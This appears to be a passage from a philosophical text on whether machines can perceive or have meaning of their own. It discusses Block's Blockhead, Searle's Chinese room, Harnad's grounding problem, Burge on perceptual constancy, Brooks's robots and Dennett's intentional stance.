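Not everyone agrees that the theory excludes ordinary computers. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that the philosopher David Chalmers has asked why they couldn't be conscious under the theory. The theory considers every way of dividing a system into parts and keeps the one with the highest score, so some grouping of a computer's components might score above zero. A supporter could reply that a few transistors with a tiny score wouldn't give the robot a perspective on the hall. Barrett and colleagues accept that the theory implies tiny traces of something like consciousness throughout space. But they argue that Φ isn't well defined for real physical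 systems, and report that nobody has ever calculated it for one, whether a brain or a computer.

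## Why a purely reactive system is said to see nothing

The third premise of the old argument is that a purely reactive system has neither attention nor a perspective. The number of systems this covers depends on what "reactive" means, and people who say a machine "only reacts" may mean any of four things. A toy car with a steering motor and ten on-off sensors can serve as an example.

- *A fixed response to the current input.* The state of the sensors now settles what the car does now, whatever happened earlier. This is the strict meaning.
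- *A lookup table over histories.* The car's action depends on everything its sensors have registered so far, but it finds the action by looking up the whole sequence in a stored list.
- *One-way processing.* Signals travel from the sensors to the motor, and no later stage affects an earlier one.
- *Mechanism.* Everything the car does results from its parts acting on one another.

The output of a table over histories depends on the past, so the table isn't reactive in the strict sense. A brain is full of feedback, but most scientists think it is as much a mechanism as the car is.

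The two kinds of table also differ in size. Ten on-off sensors have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, so a table over the current input needs 1,024 entries. Each further step of history multiplies that number by 1,024. A table over 20-step histories therefore needs 2²⁰⁰ entries, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Writing a billion entries a second, it would take about 5 × 10⁴³ years to finish. Yet a car with a single on-off memory cell could follow a rule that depends on its whole history, such as turning left whenever its first sensor has come on an odd number of times.

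### A separate arrangement for every action

Hubert Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* quotes a passage in which Descartes allows that machines might do many things as well as people, or better, but expects them to fail at others. Descartes called reason "a universal instrument" that works in all sorts of situations, whereas a machine's parts need a particular arrangement for each action. He thought no machine could in practice contain enough arrangements to act in every situation as reason makes us act, and he concluded that people must have an immaterial soul.

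Descartes was right about tables, as the 20-step table shows, but a machine doesn't need a separate arrangement for each action. A pocket calculator uses the same circuit for every addition, including pairs of numbers that nobody has added before. Dreyfus objects that Descartes's argument is plausible only if a machine has relatively few possible states. A modern computer has so many that it could in principle respond to what looks like an unlimited range of situations.

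Even if Descartes had been right about machines, the conclusion would be about reasoning, not sight. A horse can see a fence even though it can't cope with everything that human reason can.

### A machine that stores every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block argued against the idea that being intelligent in conversation is simply having the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He supposed that somebody had built the impossible table of replies.

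Block's machine takes part in typed conversations that last an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers goes through them all and stores those in which the second speaker makes sense. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. The judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines, and so on. In a later version, from Block's *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, the programmers choose the replies that his Aunt Bubbles would give. If the judge asks the machine to explain general relativity, it might reply, "Ask my nephew, he's the professor." Philosophers now call this machine Blockhead.

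Block argues as follows.

1. The machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything the judge types.
2. It has no intelligence, because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.
3. So the capacity to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

He compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that the person copying the moves can play chess.

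Block extends the argument to systems with senses. He imagines Martians whose eyes send their brains a series of black-and-white dot pictures, like old newspaper photographs. Only finitely many such series are possible in a given time, so programmers could in principle store a response to each. A robot that used these stored responses would act just like a person in every situation and still have no intelligence. If Block is right, no amount of correct behaviour around a cup proves that a robot understands what is in front of it, but showing that the robot cannot see would take a further argument.

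The obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block cites an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, the machine needs a table of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies, fairly, that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. But the table's size means that a real machine that converses well for an hour on whatever topic comes up isn't using such a table.

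Someone could therefore amend the definition to say that intelligence is replying sensibly without a list or search that grows exponentially. Block answers that this concedes his main point, since it puts a condition on what happens inside the machine. He adds that people may not meet the condition either, because our methods might become unmanageable for long enough tasks and work only because ordinary tasks are short.

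Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its internal processes. If so, the example doesn't show that the processes matter. The machine's behaviour differs from ours in that it runs out of conversation after an hour. Block points out that people also stop eventually, because they die. We could say that people could go on for ever with unlimited memory and enough motivation, but that treats memory and motivation as parts of a mind, which behaviourists wanted to avoid. This works against strict behaviourists, but other people can talk about inner mechanisms and say that Blockhead lacks the right ones.

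It is harder to say what the right ones are. Block suggests that his machine lacks a kind of "richness" that may involve applying general principles of learning and problem-solving, and he wishes he could say more. He allows that a machine with such principles would have intelligence of its own, even though people had built it. But he thinks a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body isn't intelligent either, although it stores no replies that anybody thought of in advance. So the fact that the programmers did all the thinking can't be the whole reason for denying a machine intelligence.

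Blockhead isn't reactive in the strict sense, because each reply depends on the whole conversation so far. The example therefore counts against systems that store every answer separately, but has little bearing on systems that work out their answers.

### From the details to the whole

Integrated information theory denies that a one-way network has any perspective. Dreyfus gives a different argument, based on what perceiving is like. He says perception can't run only from the details to the whole, because we grasp a whole object first, and this affects how its parts look. A hazy layer on an apple looks like dust if we think the apple is made of wax, and like moisture if we think it is fresh. If you reach for a glass of water and get milk, the first sip tastes of neither. Once you realise it is milk, you can tell whether it is fresh or sour.

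Dreyfus thought that computers had to work in the opposite direction, building up the whole from separately defined details. His examples are good evidence that expectations shape human perception, but they don't show that a one-way network couldn't do something similar. Such a network can process all parts of a picture together, so a waxy shine on one side of the apple can change how it classifies the haze on the other. Any feedback network that runs for a fixed number of steps also has a one-way copy with the same outputs, as the unfolding argument showed.

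Dreyfus also thought machines that transcribe speech were unlikely to improve much, because people hear the same sound differently depending on the meaning they expect. Ordinary phones now transcribe speech. Machines can evidently use context to interpret details, whether or not they experience anything like the change in the taste of the milk.

### Leibniz's mill

Leibniz argued that no mechanism could explain perception, in a passage that opens *Intentionality and Cognitivism* (McClamrock, 1984). He imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing one another, but nothing that explains a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to something with no parts.

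A visitor might fail to find the perception because it isn't in any one part. Inside an enlarged clock, we would see wheels turning wheels, but no single wheel would tell the time. To understand how the clock tells the time, we would have to know how the wheels work together and how their turning corresponds to the length of the day.

What a state is about may also depend on things outside the mill. McClamrock quotes the philosopher William Lycan, who says that what a mental state is about depends partly on the objects in the environment that helped cause it. If so, a visitor who never leaves the mill can't find out what its states are about.

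The passage is more troubling if "perception" means conscious experience. It is hard to see how any arrangement of wheels could explain the taste of milk. But an enlarged brain would look much like a mill, with cells in place of wheels, so anyone who thinks that brains produce experience must reject the argument. The argument also gives no reason to exclude reactive systems in particular, since adding memory and feedback to a mill would only add more wheels.

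### Two surfaces that send the same light

These arguments leave unclear what an eye has that a photocell lacks. Burge's answer is perceptual constancy. In *Reply to Block* (2014), he says that the earliest states in a perceptual system only register, whereas perceptual states always belong to capacities for constancy.

A simple calculation shows what such a capacity does. The light leaving a matt surface is roughly the light falling on it (the illumination) multiplied by the fraction the surface reflects (its reflectance).

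light = illumination × reflectance

White paper with a reflectance of 0.9 under 100 units of light sends out 90 units. Grey card with a reflectance of 0.3 under 300 units also sends out 90. A photocell that receives only this light is in the same state in both cases. Suppose each surface lies next to another with a reflectance of 0.6, and a device divides the reading from each surface by the reading from its neighbour.

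| Surface | Its light | Neighbour's light | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper, both under 100 units | 90 | 60 | 1.5 |
| Grey card, both under 300 units | 90 | 180 | 0.5 |
| Grey card under 300 units, neighbour shaded to 100 | 90 | 60 | 1.5 |

The device can distinguish the paper from the card using the first two ratios. If it uses a reflectance of 0.6 for the neighbour, it can multiply each ratio by 0.6 to recover the reflectances, 0.9 and 0.3. Changing the lamp makes no difference as long as both surfaces get the same light. In the last row they don't, so the device classifies the grey card as white paper.

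The device can do this with only the two current readings, without memory or feedback. If each reading had 256 possible values, a table with 65,536 entries could replace the division. So a strictly reactive system can have at least a simple form of constancy. If that were enough for perception, the old argument's conclusion would be false.

But Burge also says that perceptual states always come with short-term perceptual memory and anticipation, and that all of these help guide action. On his view, a strictly reactive system still perceives nothing, because it has no memory. This supports the old argument's conclusion without relying on its premise about attention.

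### Does a camera that corrects for lighting perceive?

Many digital cameras estimate the colour of the light and adjust the picture so that white paper comes out white. In *Origins of Objectivity*, Burge says that constancies are sufficient for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary. The sufficiency claim seems to make the camera a perceiver, but Burge can deny this in two ways.

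The first is to say that the camera only imitates constancy. Burge says this about the salmon, which can find its way by smell back to the stream where it hatched. He grants that the salmon's sense of smell mimics constancy of direction, but denies that this is real constancy without genuine representation. This threatens to make the criterion circular. We were supposed to use constancy to identify which sensory states represent things, but now we need to know which ones do before we can recognise constancy.

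Burge does give an independent reason for the salmon. As far as anyone knows, no state of its sense of smell specifies both the direction and the distance of a source, so the fish has to keep sampling the water. But this test suits sight much better than smell. The salmon recognises its home stream even though the mixture of chemicals in the water keeps changing, and it seems odd to say that it senses nothing beyond its own nostrils. If smelling the stream counts as perceiving it, either smell has constancies of its own or perception doesn't need the kind of constancy Burge requires.

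Burge's second answer is better. He holds that perception belongs to a whole individual and helps it find food, avoid danger and move around. The camera uses its estimate only to produce a picture for someone else.

But suppose that engineers put the camera on a robot that collects white paper. The robot remembers where it last saw a sheet, and when one blows across the floor it reaches for the place where the sheet is about to be. It now has constancy, memory, anticipation and action. Burge could still ask whether its states are about paper in their own right or only because its builders wanted paper. That is a reasonable question, but constancy can't answer it. ("Whether vision models see what they describe" discusses tests of constancy in real machines.)

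### Getting the colour wrong

The shaded neighbour in the last row of the table matters because the device seems to make a mistake, which the supermarket door didn't do by itself. Burge thinks the function of perceptual states is to represent things accurately. In his interview with Muñoz-Suárez, he argues that vision science explains how we see accurately and when we fall for illusions, and that talk of information or usefulness is not specific enough to replace these explanations.

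*Burge on perception and sensation* (2016) argues that Burge hasn't secured the distinction between perceiving and merely sensing. One reason for doubt is that the ratio of 1.5 in the table is itself a feature of the light that reaches the device. (Foster and Nascimento showed in 1994 that ratios between the responses of the eye's colour receptors could in principle support constancy for relations between colours.) A critic can therefore say that the device registers ratios, just as a photocell registers brightness. The device would then be registering 1.5 correctly in the last row, and the mistake about the card would be ours.

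It would be hard to resist this description if the device never used anything but that ratio.

A better case for Burge would be a visual system that reached the same estimate from ratios in one scene and from highlights or the edges of shadows in another. Those patterns of light may have nothing in common except the surface that produced them, so an explanation of what the system does would naturally mention the surface.

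Adams and Maher (2017), in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, accept that constancies are impressive but deny that they are enough for accuracy or inaccuracy. Their first objection concerns shivering, which mammals do when their core temperature falls too low. Shivering has the function of indicating such a fall and can misfire when there hasn't been one, yet it isn't a perception. On Adams and Maher's reading, Burge's reason is that shivering responds to the animal's own body, whereas a constancy responds to something further away. They ask why distance should matter. Burge says that constancies separate appearance from reality, but the image of a table on the retina is just as real as the table.

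They also doubt that it matters whether the image varies. A sphere has the same outline from every angle, yet we see spheres just as we see cubes. Burge can easily reply that the outline still grows as we approach and the shading changes with the light. For shivering, he has to reply that its usefulness explains it fully, without any mention of accuracy. That brings us back to his claim about what vision science needs to explain.

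Their second objection starts from the fact that constancy is imperfect. On a motorway, a painted dash between the lanes seems to grow from about one metre to about three as a driver approaches it. Healthy visual systems constantly make errors like this, and the mechanisms that produce them can't correct them. Adams and Maher think that a system is subject to a standard in its own right only if it can change its behaviour when it fails to meet it. A window that ought to be shut doesn't qualify, because someone else has to shut it. They conclude that constancy mechanisms on their own have only derived intentionality.

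One suggestion is that a larger system might supply the missing ability to correct errors. There is some evidence that adult vervet monkeys punish infants for giving alarm calls when there is no predator. If so, the monkeys' visual experiences might belong to a system that can correct its own errors.

However, the ability to correct errors seems too common to show that a system has a perspective. An autofocus camera readjusts its lens when the picture is blurred, so it changes its behaviour when it falls short of a standard, but few people would think this gives it a perspective on what it photographs. Adams and Maher would have to explain why sharpness is the wrong kind of standard, and what makes a correction a response to inaccuracy in particular.

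### Seeing without doing anything

Burge agrees with Olivi that receiving an impression isn't enough for perceiving, but disagrees about what else is needed. The 90 units of light from the paper could have come from many combinations of surface and lamp. The visual system settles on one combination through processes that favour the usual causes of such light. These processes follow principles, but Burge denies that the perceiver, or even the visual system, applies them as rules. The principles describe what happens in the system, much as Kepler's laws describe the motion of planets.

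In the interview, Burge adds that much of this happens far too fast for introspection. If he is right, people see the paper as white through a process as automatic as anything in a camera, so we can't deny that a machine sees merely because its responses are automatic.

This is a serious problem for the claim that perceiving is an act of attention, but it doesn't refute every version of that claim. Digestion is automatic too, but it begins only when someone eats. Attention might likewise be needed to start the process that ends in seeing, even if the rest is automatic. The experiments on unattended scenes are evidence against a strong version of this proposal, but Burge's point about automatic processing doesn't rule it out.

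### Robots without a model

In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built robots that did surprisingly well without an internal model of their surroundings. Most earlier robots had built such a model, made a plan and then acted on it. Brooks connected sensors to motors through layers of simple behaviours that all ran at once. He defended this approach in *Intelligence without representation* (1991), arguing that a robot could use the world itself as its model.

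A robot called Allen had one control layer that kept it away from obstacles, a second that sent it off in a random direction every ten seconds or so, and a third that made it head for distant places. Another robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. One behaviour drove it until a can was in front of its arm, but sent the arm no message that a can was there. The arm began to reach when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke a beam of infrared light between its fingers.

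Herbert had no plan for collecting cans, and its hand would close on anything that broke the beam, though someone watching would naturally say that it was looking for cans. Block could only imagine a machine whose behaviour suggests more understanding than it has, and Herbert is a real example. It is also evidence against Descartes, because a few simple arrangements produced suitable actions in offices that nobody had described to the robot.

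Neither robot was strictly reactive. Allen needed a timer to trigger changes of direction, and Brooks's design allowed small amounts of stored information in each layer. Toto, a later robot from the same laboratory, stored landmarks so it could return to places it had visited. A system can do a great deal without a model of its surroundings, but if its current sensor readings can't guide it back to a place, it needs some record of that place to return.

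### A language model with notes and tools

Language models are a harder case. At each step, a model uses the text so far to calculate a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and a random draw picks one. The calculation is a fixed response to the whole text but not to the user's latest message alone, because the same message can get a different answer later in a conversation. If the model can save notes to a file, its answer can also depend on something that happened months ago. So whether the system is reactive in the strict sense depends on whether we count the text and the notes as part of the system or as its current input.

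A language model can't be a lookup table like Blockhead. With a vocabulary of 100,000 items, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts that are 1,000 items long, and a model with a trillion (10¹²) stored numbers has far too few to hold a response to each. It may have memorised some passages, but it has to compute its response to almost every text it receives. Block's reason for denying that Blockhead understands therefore doesn't apply to the model, but this doesn't show that the way the model computes responses amounts to understanding.

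A language model usually calculates each word in one direction, from the text so far to the probabilities for the next word. The chosen word then becomes part of the text for the next step, and the result of a search or a program can change everything the model does afterwards. The whole system therefore has feedback, some of which passes through the outside world. It is also a mechanism, but most scientific accounts describe the brain as one too.

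None of this shows that the model perceives anything. Suppose one of its tools is a thermometer that sends it the text "20 degrees". The model's next words may depend on that reading, its notes and everything else in the conversation. But its only contact with the warmth of the room is through a numeral and a word whose meanings people had already settled.

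## Whether a machine's meaning is its own or borrowed

An encyclopedia entry on Paris has derived intentionality, which means it is about the city only through the people who write it, read it and settle what its words mean. A reader's thought about Paris seems to have original intentionality, because it is about the city without anyone having to interpret it first.

Suppose a programmer copies an encyclopedia into a computer and turns its index into a program that answers typed questions. If someone asks which river runs through Paris, the program answers "the Seine", and a visitor might think a person was typing. But the program is still a tool for looking things up, and copying words from paper to a disk doesn't seem enough to give them a meaning of their own. Engineers could keep improving the program until it followed long conversations and corrected its own mistakes. It is hard to say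 which improvement, if any, would make its answers mean something to the program itself.

In Searle's test, you run a machine's program yourself and ask whether you understand anything as a result. In Dennett's, you watch the machine from the outside, treat it as if it had beliefs and desires, and see how well you can predict what it does. The two tests tend to give opposite answers about the same machine.

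### Running the program yourself

Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. (He had no objection to using programs as tools for studying the mind.) His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale. It used stored information about what usually happens in restaurants to answer questions about restaurant stories, such as the one about the burned hamburger.

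In the Chinese room, Searle does the work of such a program by hand. He receives three batches of Chinese writing, which the people outside call a script, a story and a set of questions, but to him they are only shapes to match. We can set out the argument like this.

1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle runs the program in the room.
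3. He doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
4. So running the right program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

The argument doesn't depend on the details of Schank's program, because a better program would only give Searle more rules to follow. He explains the result by saying that programs are formal, meaning they identify symbols by shape alone. A computer that prints "4" when someone types "2 plus 2" doesn't understand that "4" means four. In his words, it has "a syntax but no semantics", because it has rules for arranging symbols, but the symbols have meaning only in the minds of the people who write the program and read its output.

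Searle accepts that machines can think. He says that we are machines ourselves, and that an artificial nervous system or a Martian with a differently made brain might also think. In his view, understanding depends on the physical powers of the brain, much as photosynthesis depends on chemistry. He argues that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet, so we shouldn't expect a simulation of understanding to understand. This comparison assumes that understanding is like rain. Critics can say that it is more like arithmetic, where a calculator that simulates someone doing a sum still produces a real answer.

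### The man and the system

Most people accept that Searle wouldn't understand Chinese, so critics usually attack the first premise. According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a larger system that includes the rulebook, his notes and the stacks of symbols. The system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a computer might understand something that its processor alone doesn't.

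Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and even work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He infers that the system wouldn't either, because it is a part of him.

Searle considers the reply that he now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He answers that they are nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He adds that if inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, we would have to say that his stomach understands, since we can describe digestion as information processing too. The stomach is a weak comparison, though. We can treat any single event in it as a symbol, but nobody has found a way to read a week's digestion as sensible answers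 to questions about restaurants.

The most serious objection to Searle is that he relies on what the man notices. The man's lack of understanding doesn't guarantee that nothing inside him understands. GY's correct judgements and people's good guesses about a word on the tip of their tongue suggest that a brain can hold information that the person can't report in the ordinary way. Suppose someone asks the memorised program in Chinese whether it likes hamburgers, and it answers that it can't stand them, although Searle loves them. If that answer expresses anyone's opinion, it isn't Searle's, so asking him what he understands may not reveal whether something else in him understands Chinese.

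Searle can fairly reply that only the program's behaviour suggests there is anyone besides the man running the program to ask, and his example was meant to show that behaviour isn't enough. The systems reply explains how a machine could understand even though the man doesn't, but it provides no evidence that any machine does.

In a variation, the program simulates every nerve cell in the brain of a Chinese speaker instead of storing facts about restaurants. Searle imagines a man doing this with water pipes, whose connections match those between the cells. The man looks up which valves to turn. Searle thinks it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. But each cell in a real speaker's brain understands as little as a valve does. Searle therefore has to answer that brain cells have powers that valves lack, and the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that.

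If someone puts a plate of hamburgers in front of the man who has memorised the rulebook and asks him in Chinese for one, he will write an excellent reply but won't know to hand one over. This failure shows in his behaviour, whatever he notices about himself, and the robot reply tries to repair it.

### Adding cameras and motors

In the robot reply, the computer is inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. The robot can walk about, hammer nails and pick up a hamburger. Supporters of the reply say that the robot, unlike Schank's program, would really understand. They also claim that it would see, so the reply bears directly on the old argument about perceiving.

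Searle first points out a concession here: if a robot needs cameras and motors to understand, then understanding isn't just a matter of manipulating symbols. He is right, and this is a serious problem for anyone who thought the program was enough. But it doesn't affect the question of whether a machine could perceive, because nobody expects a program to see without a camera.

Searle then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's arms and legs, but he doesn't know this. He doesn't see what is in front of the camera, and he doesn't intend to move the limbs. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves only because of its wiring and program.

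Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, gave what became the standard reply, that symbols get their meaning from being connected to the world in the right way. If so, the man in the robot can't easily tell what his symbols mean, because the connections that matter are mostly outside the room. Two rooms could have identical rulebooks. In one, a certain symbol arrives when the camera faces a hamburger, and the man's response makes the arm reach for it. In the other, a machine plays back a recording of the same symbols, and his responses go nowhere. The man would notice no difference. So if causal contact does change what the symbols are about, Searle's test can't detect the change, and the man's failure to understand the symbols is not evidence for or against Fodor's reply.

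The same point applies to sight. Burge argued that automatic processes produce seeing and that the resulting perception belongs to the whole animal. A man who carries out those processes for a robot does the job of a patch of brain tissue, so we would expect him not to see the hamburger whether or not the robot does.

Searle admits that we could not resist crediting a robot with intentionality if it behaved just like a person and we knew nothing more about it. Once we learned that a man inside was matching meaningless symbols, he says, we would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". Dogs are different, he argues, because we can't make sense of their behaviour without supposing that they have minds, and we can see that they are made of the same sort of stuff as we are.

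If we looked inside a dog's head, we would find cells exchanging signals, and no cell would know anything about bones. We wouldn't conclude from this that the dog had no mind. Searle's comparison of dogs and robots therefore depends on what they are made of. Dogs being made like us is good evidence that they have minds. A robot being made differently is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because Searle doesn't say which powers of the brain produce intentionality and leaves it to science to discover what else might have them.

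### A dictionary with no way out

Fodor's rejoinder leaves open what "the right way" is. The photocell in a supermarket door is causally connected to shoppers, and almost every event has causes that it doesn't represent. Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) argues that explaining the right connection is nearly the same task as explaining the mind, so calling for a connection hardly counts as a solution.

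Harnad illustrates the problem with a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. If you knew no Chinese and looked up a word, you would find only more Chinese words, which would lead only to others. Someone who already speaks another language might break the code, as people have deciphered ancient scripts, because they know what people tend to write about. But someone trying to learn a first language from the dictionary would never get from the symbols to what they mean. Harnad thinks a mind that consisted only of symbols would have the same problem.

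Harnad's proposed solution has three stages. First, a system copies the patterns that objects cast on its senses, such as the shapes of horses on the retina. It can compare these copies to judge how alike two sights are. Second, it learns which features of the patterns reliably separate horses from things it might confuse with them, such as donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features. Third, it combines grounded names to describe new categories. If it has learned "horse" and "young" from experience, it can learn "foal" from the words "a horse that is young", without having seen a foal. Harnad suggests that neural networks could do the learning in the second stage.

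Searle's conclusion that a program isn't enough doesn't rule out Harnad's system, because its first two stages don't manipulate symbols. Harnad says that meaning comes in only when the names can combine into statements. Until then, the copies made in the first stage don't mean horses any more than an image in a camera does, and the features learned in the second don't mean anything either.

This explains how a word could be connected to things and not only to other words, but it is less clear that the connection makes the meaning the system's own. Suppose that the feature detector responds to horses and also to a very good model of a horse. We want to say that it is right about the horses and wrong about the model, but someone could equally say that it detects horse-shaped things and is right both times. Combining the name with other names doesn't settle which of these it means, since "a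 horse-shaped thing that is young" is as good a description as "a horse that is young".

### Predicting from beliefs

Dennett thinks we should stop looking inside the machine for something that settles such questions. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes several ways to predict what a thing will do. We can use physics, as a cook does to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner. If we know what something is for, we can predict that it will work as intended, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. When neither method is practical, we can adopt what Dennett calls the intentional stance.

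1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its position in the world and its purpose. As a first approximation, it believes every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have. For people, the basic ones include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain.
4. Predict that it will do whatever would further those desires if those beliefs were true.

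The method allows for mistakes, but each one needs an explanation. Someone who falsely believes there is a snake on a bar stool may believe this because it really seems to him that he sees one. We also start by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational, and lower our expectations when it falls short.

The procedure works for a chess computer. Without knowing anything about its circuits, we can predict that it will not take a knight if it can see that doing so would later lose it a rook. Dennett's main claim is that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in great quantity by this method "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer", because having beliefs consists in being predictable in this way. He still regards beliefs as objective, because whether the predictions come true is a matter of fact, but he thinks we can recognise beliefs only by adopting the stance.

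Dennett imagines that we could predict some people's lives from their dates of birth. We could then call those people astrological systems, and we would want to know why the method worked on them. No such people exist, but the intentional stance works on many systems, and for Dennett that difference makes ascribing beliefs more than a superstition.

### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett's best-known example is the device that accepts or rejects coins in an American soft-drink machine. He calls it a two-bitser, because "two bits" is slang for a quarter. When someone puts in a quarter, the device enters a physical state he labels Q, and the machine takes the coin. Some worthless metal discs also put the device into Q, and it occasionally rejects a real quarter.

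When the device accepts a disc as a quarter, its owner calls this an error. But the disc affects the device as the laws of physics require, and nothing in the device marks the event as a failure. The device counts as a quarter detector, rather than a detector of quarters and certain discs, only because the people who built it and use it want quarters.

Someone now ships the device to Panama and installs it in a drinks machine. The Panamanian quarter-balboa has a different design from the American quarter, but for years American mints struck it from the same metal blanks, so coins from that period have the same weight, thickness and diameter. One of these coins puts the device into the same physical state as an American quarter does. The device's new owner wants quarter-balboas, so accepting one is now correct and accepting an American quarter is a mistake. The state that used to mean "quarter"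 now means "quarter-balboa", although nothing inside the device has changed.

Dennett asks when the meaning changed. The device may have been used in America for ten years, and its counter may still show more than a million American coins when the first Panamanian one goes in. He answers that it depends on why the device is there. If the local Pepsi-Cola dealer chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance in Panama is already correct. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, and its states acquire a meaning only when somebody puts it to use.

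Most philosophers accept this about a vending machine, but Dennett's opponents, including Searle and Fodor, think that people are different. Dennett asks them to imagine that a man called Jones is secretly moved to a planet where the animals look just like horses but belong to another species. When Jones looks at one, it causes the same state in him that horses used to cause. Either he wrongly thinks that he sees a horse, or he correctly thinks that he sees one of the local animals. Dennett's opponents hold that there must be a fact about which thought Jones is having, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett replies that Jones is in the same position as the two-bitser, and that if Jones's history and circumstances fit both descriptions equally well, there is nothing further to discover.

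This is hard to accept because each of us seems to know directly what we mean. But Jones's feeling of certainty would be the same on either description, so he can't use it to determine which is right.

### A robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett's next example is a more complex machine, since someone could blame the two-bitser's lack of original meaning on its simplicity. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs power and protection for about four hundred years, and you can't count on your descendants to look after it. Somebody might put a motorway through a fixed shelter, so you build a giant robot that carries the capsule and can move out of danger.

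The robot has to find energy, recognise threats and make plans, and you can't help because you are asleep. Other people have had the same idea, so it has to compete with their robots and decide when to form alliances. It adopts goals that you never thought of, some of which take a century to achieve. Another robot might persuade it to abandon you. It can also describe its own states and give its opinion of what they are about.

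On the view that artefacts have only derived intentionality, this robot doesn't really see or plan anything, and its states are about energy and danger only because you wanted to survive. Dennett argues against this view.

1. If the robot's meaning is borrowed, that is because someone designed it to serve a purpose other than its own.
2. Natural selection designed us, and the biologist Richard Dawkins describes our bodies as survival machines for our genes.
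3. So if the robot's meaning is borrowed, ours is borrowed too.

Dennett accepts that a machine's meaning is borrowed and that a person's is too. He says that a shopping list in someone's head has no more meaning of its own than a shopping list on paper. In both cases, what the items mean depends on their part in a larger scheme of purposes. He thinks that if any intentionality is original, it belongs to natural selection, which has no mind and represents nothing.

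The second step stretches the word "designed". The encyclopedia's meaning is borrowed from people who meant something by its words, but natural selection doesn't mean anything by us. Someone who believes in original intentionality can say that the borrowing has to stop somewhere, and that it stops with the first creatures who mean something.

The first step is also doubtful, because something can owe its existence to a purpose without owing its meaning to it. A couple might have a child because they want someone to take over the farm, but her thoughts about music aren't about farming, and nobody would say that she borrowed their meaning from her parents. This applies to the robot as much as to us. If it comes across a kind of flood barrier that nobody had invented when you fell asleep, and remembers where it is, you had no intentions about that barrier, so it is hard to see from whom the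 robot could have borrowed the memory's meaning.

The example therefore makes a good case that there is no important difference between the robot and us. It makes a weaker case that neither of us has any meaning of our own. (Millikan and Dretske draw more definite meanings from selection and learning, as "Whether a state's history and function give it meaning" explains.)

### What Dennett's test lets in

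Dennett's test seems to admit far too many things. He says that the intentional stance works on thermostats, clams and apple trees, which it describes as cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once used it to explain how to protect a water pump from lightning, saying that lightning always "wants" to find the best way to the ground but sometimes settles for second best.

Searle was answering a similar remark by the computer scientist John McCarthy, who had said that even thermostats have beliefs. He argues that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false. He adds that real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or rational, and that none of this is true of "the hunk of metal on the wall". Worst of all, if thermostats have minds, a theory of mind can no longer explain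 what separates minds from everything else.

Dennett's wording partly answers this. The intentional stance has to predict a great deal of a believer's behaviour, and we learn very little about a thermostat from it that we couldn't read off the dial. This puts the thermostat at the very bottom of a scale, though it doesn't draw a sharp line. In another defence, *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), which discusses an early version of the essay, argues that concepts such as belief make sense only within approximate theories, and that critics unfairly destroy them by demanding a definition that would settle every imaginable case. On this view, asking what a thermostat really believes is a bit like asking exactly how many grains make a heap.

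Neither defence deals with Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a gigantic table. You could predict its conversation very well by asking what Block's Aunt Bubbles would believe and want. If having beliefs only requires that such predictions succeed, the machine has as many beliefs as she does. Dennett has to accept this or add a condition about what goes on inside the machine.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes a condition that would exclude the table. Let *N* be the number of independent outputs that a system can produce and *C* the length of its full description in bits. Its "intelligence density" is then

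density = log₂ *N* / *C*

A table of the products of single-digit numbers has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is about 6.6/700, or 0.01. If we extend the table to larger numbers, *C* grows much faster than log₂ *N*, and the density falls towards zero. A program for long multiplication stays the same length however large the numbers become, so its density rises without limit. Choi says the program knows multiplication and the table has only memorised it.

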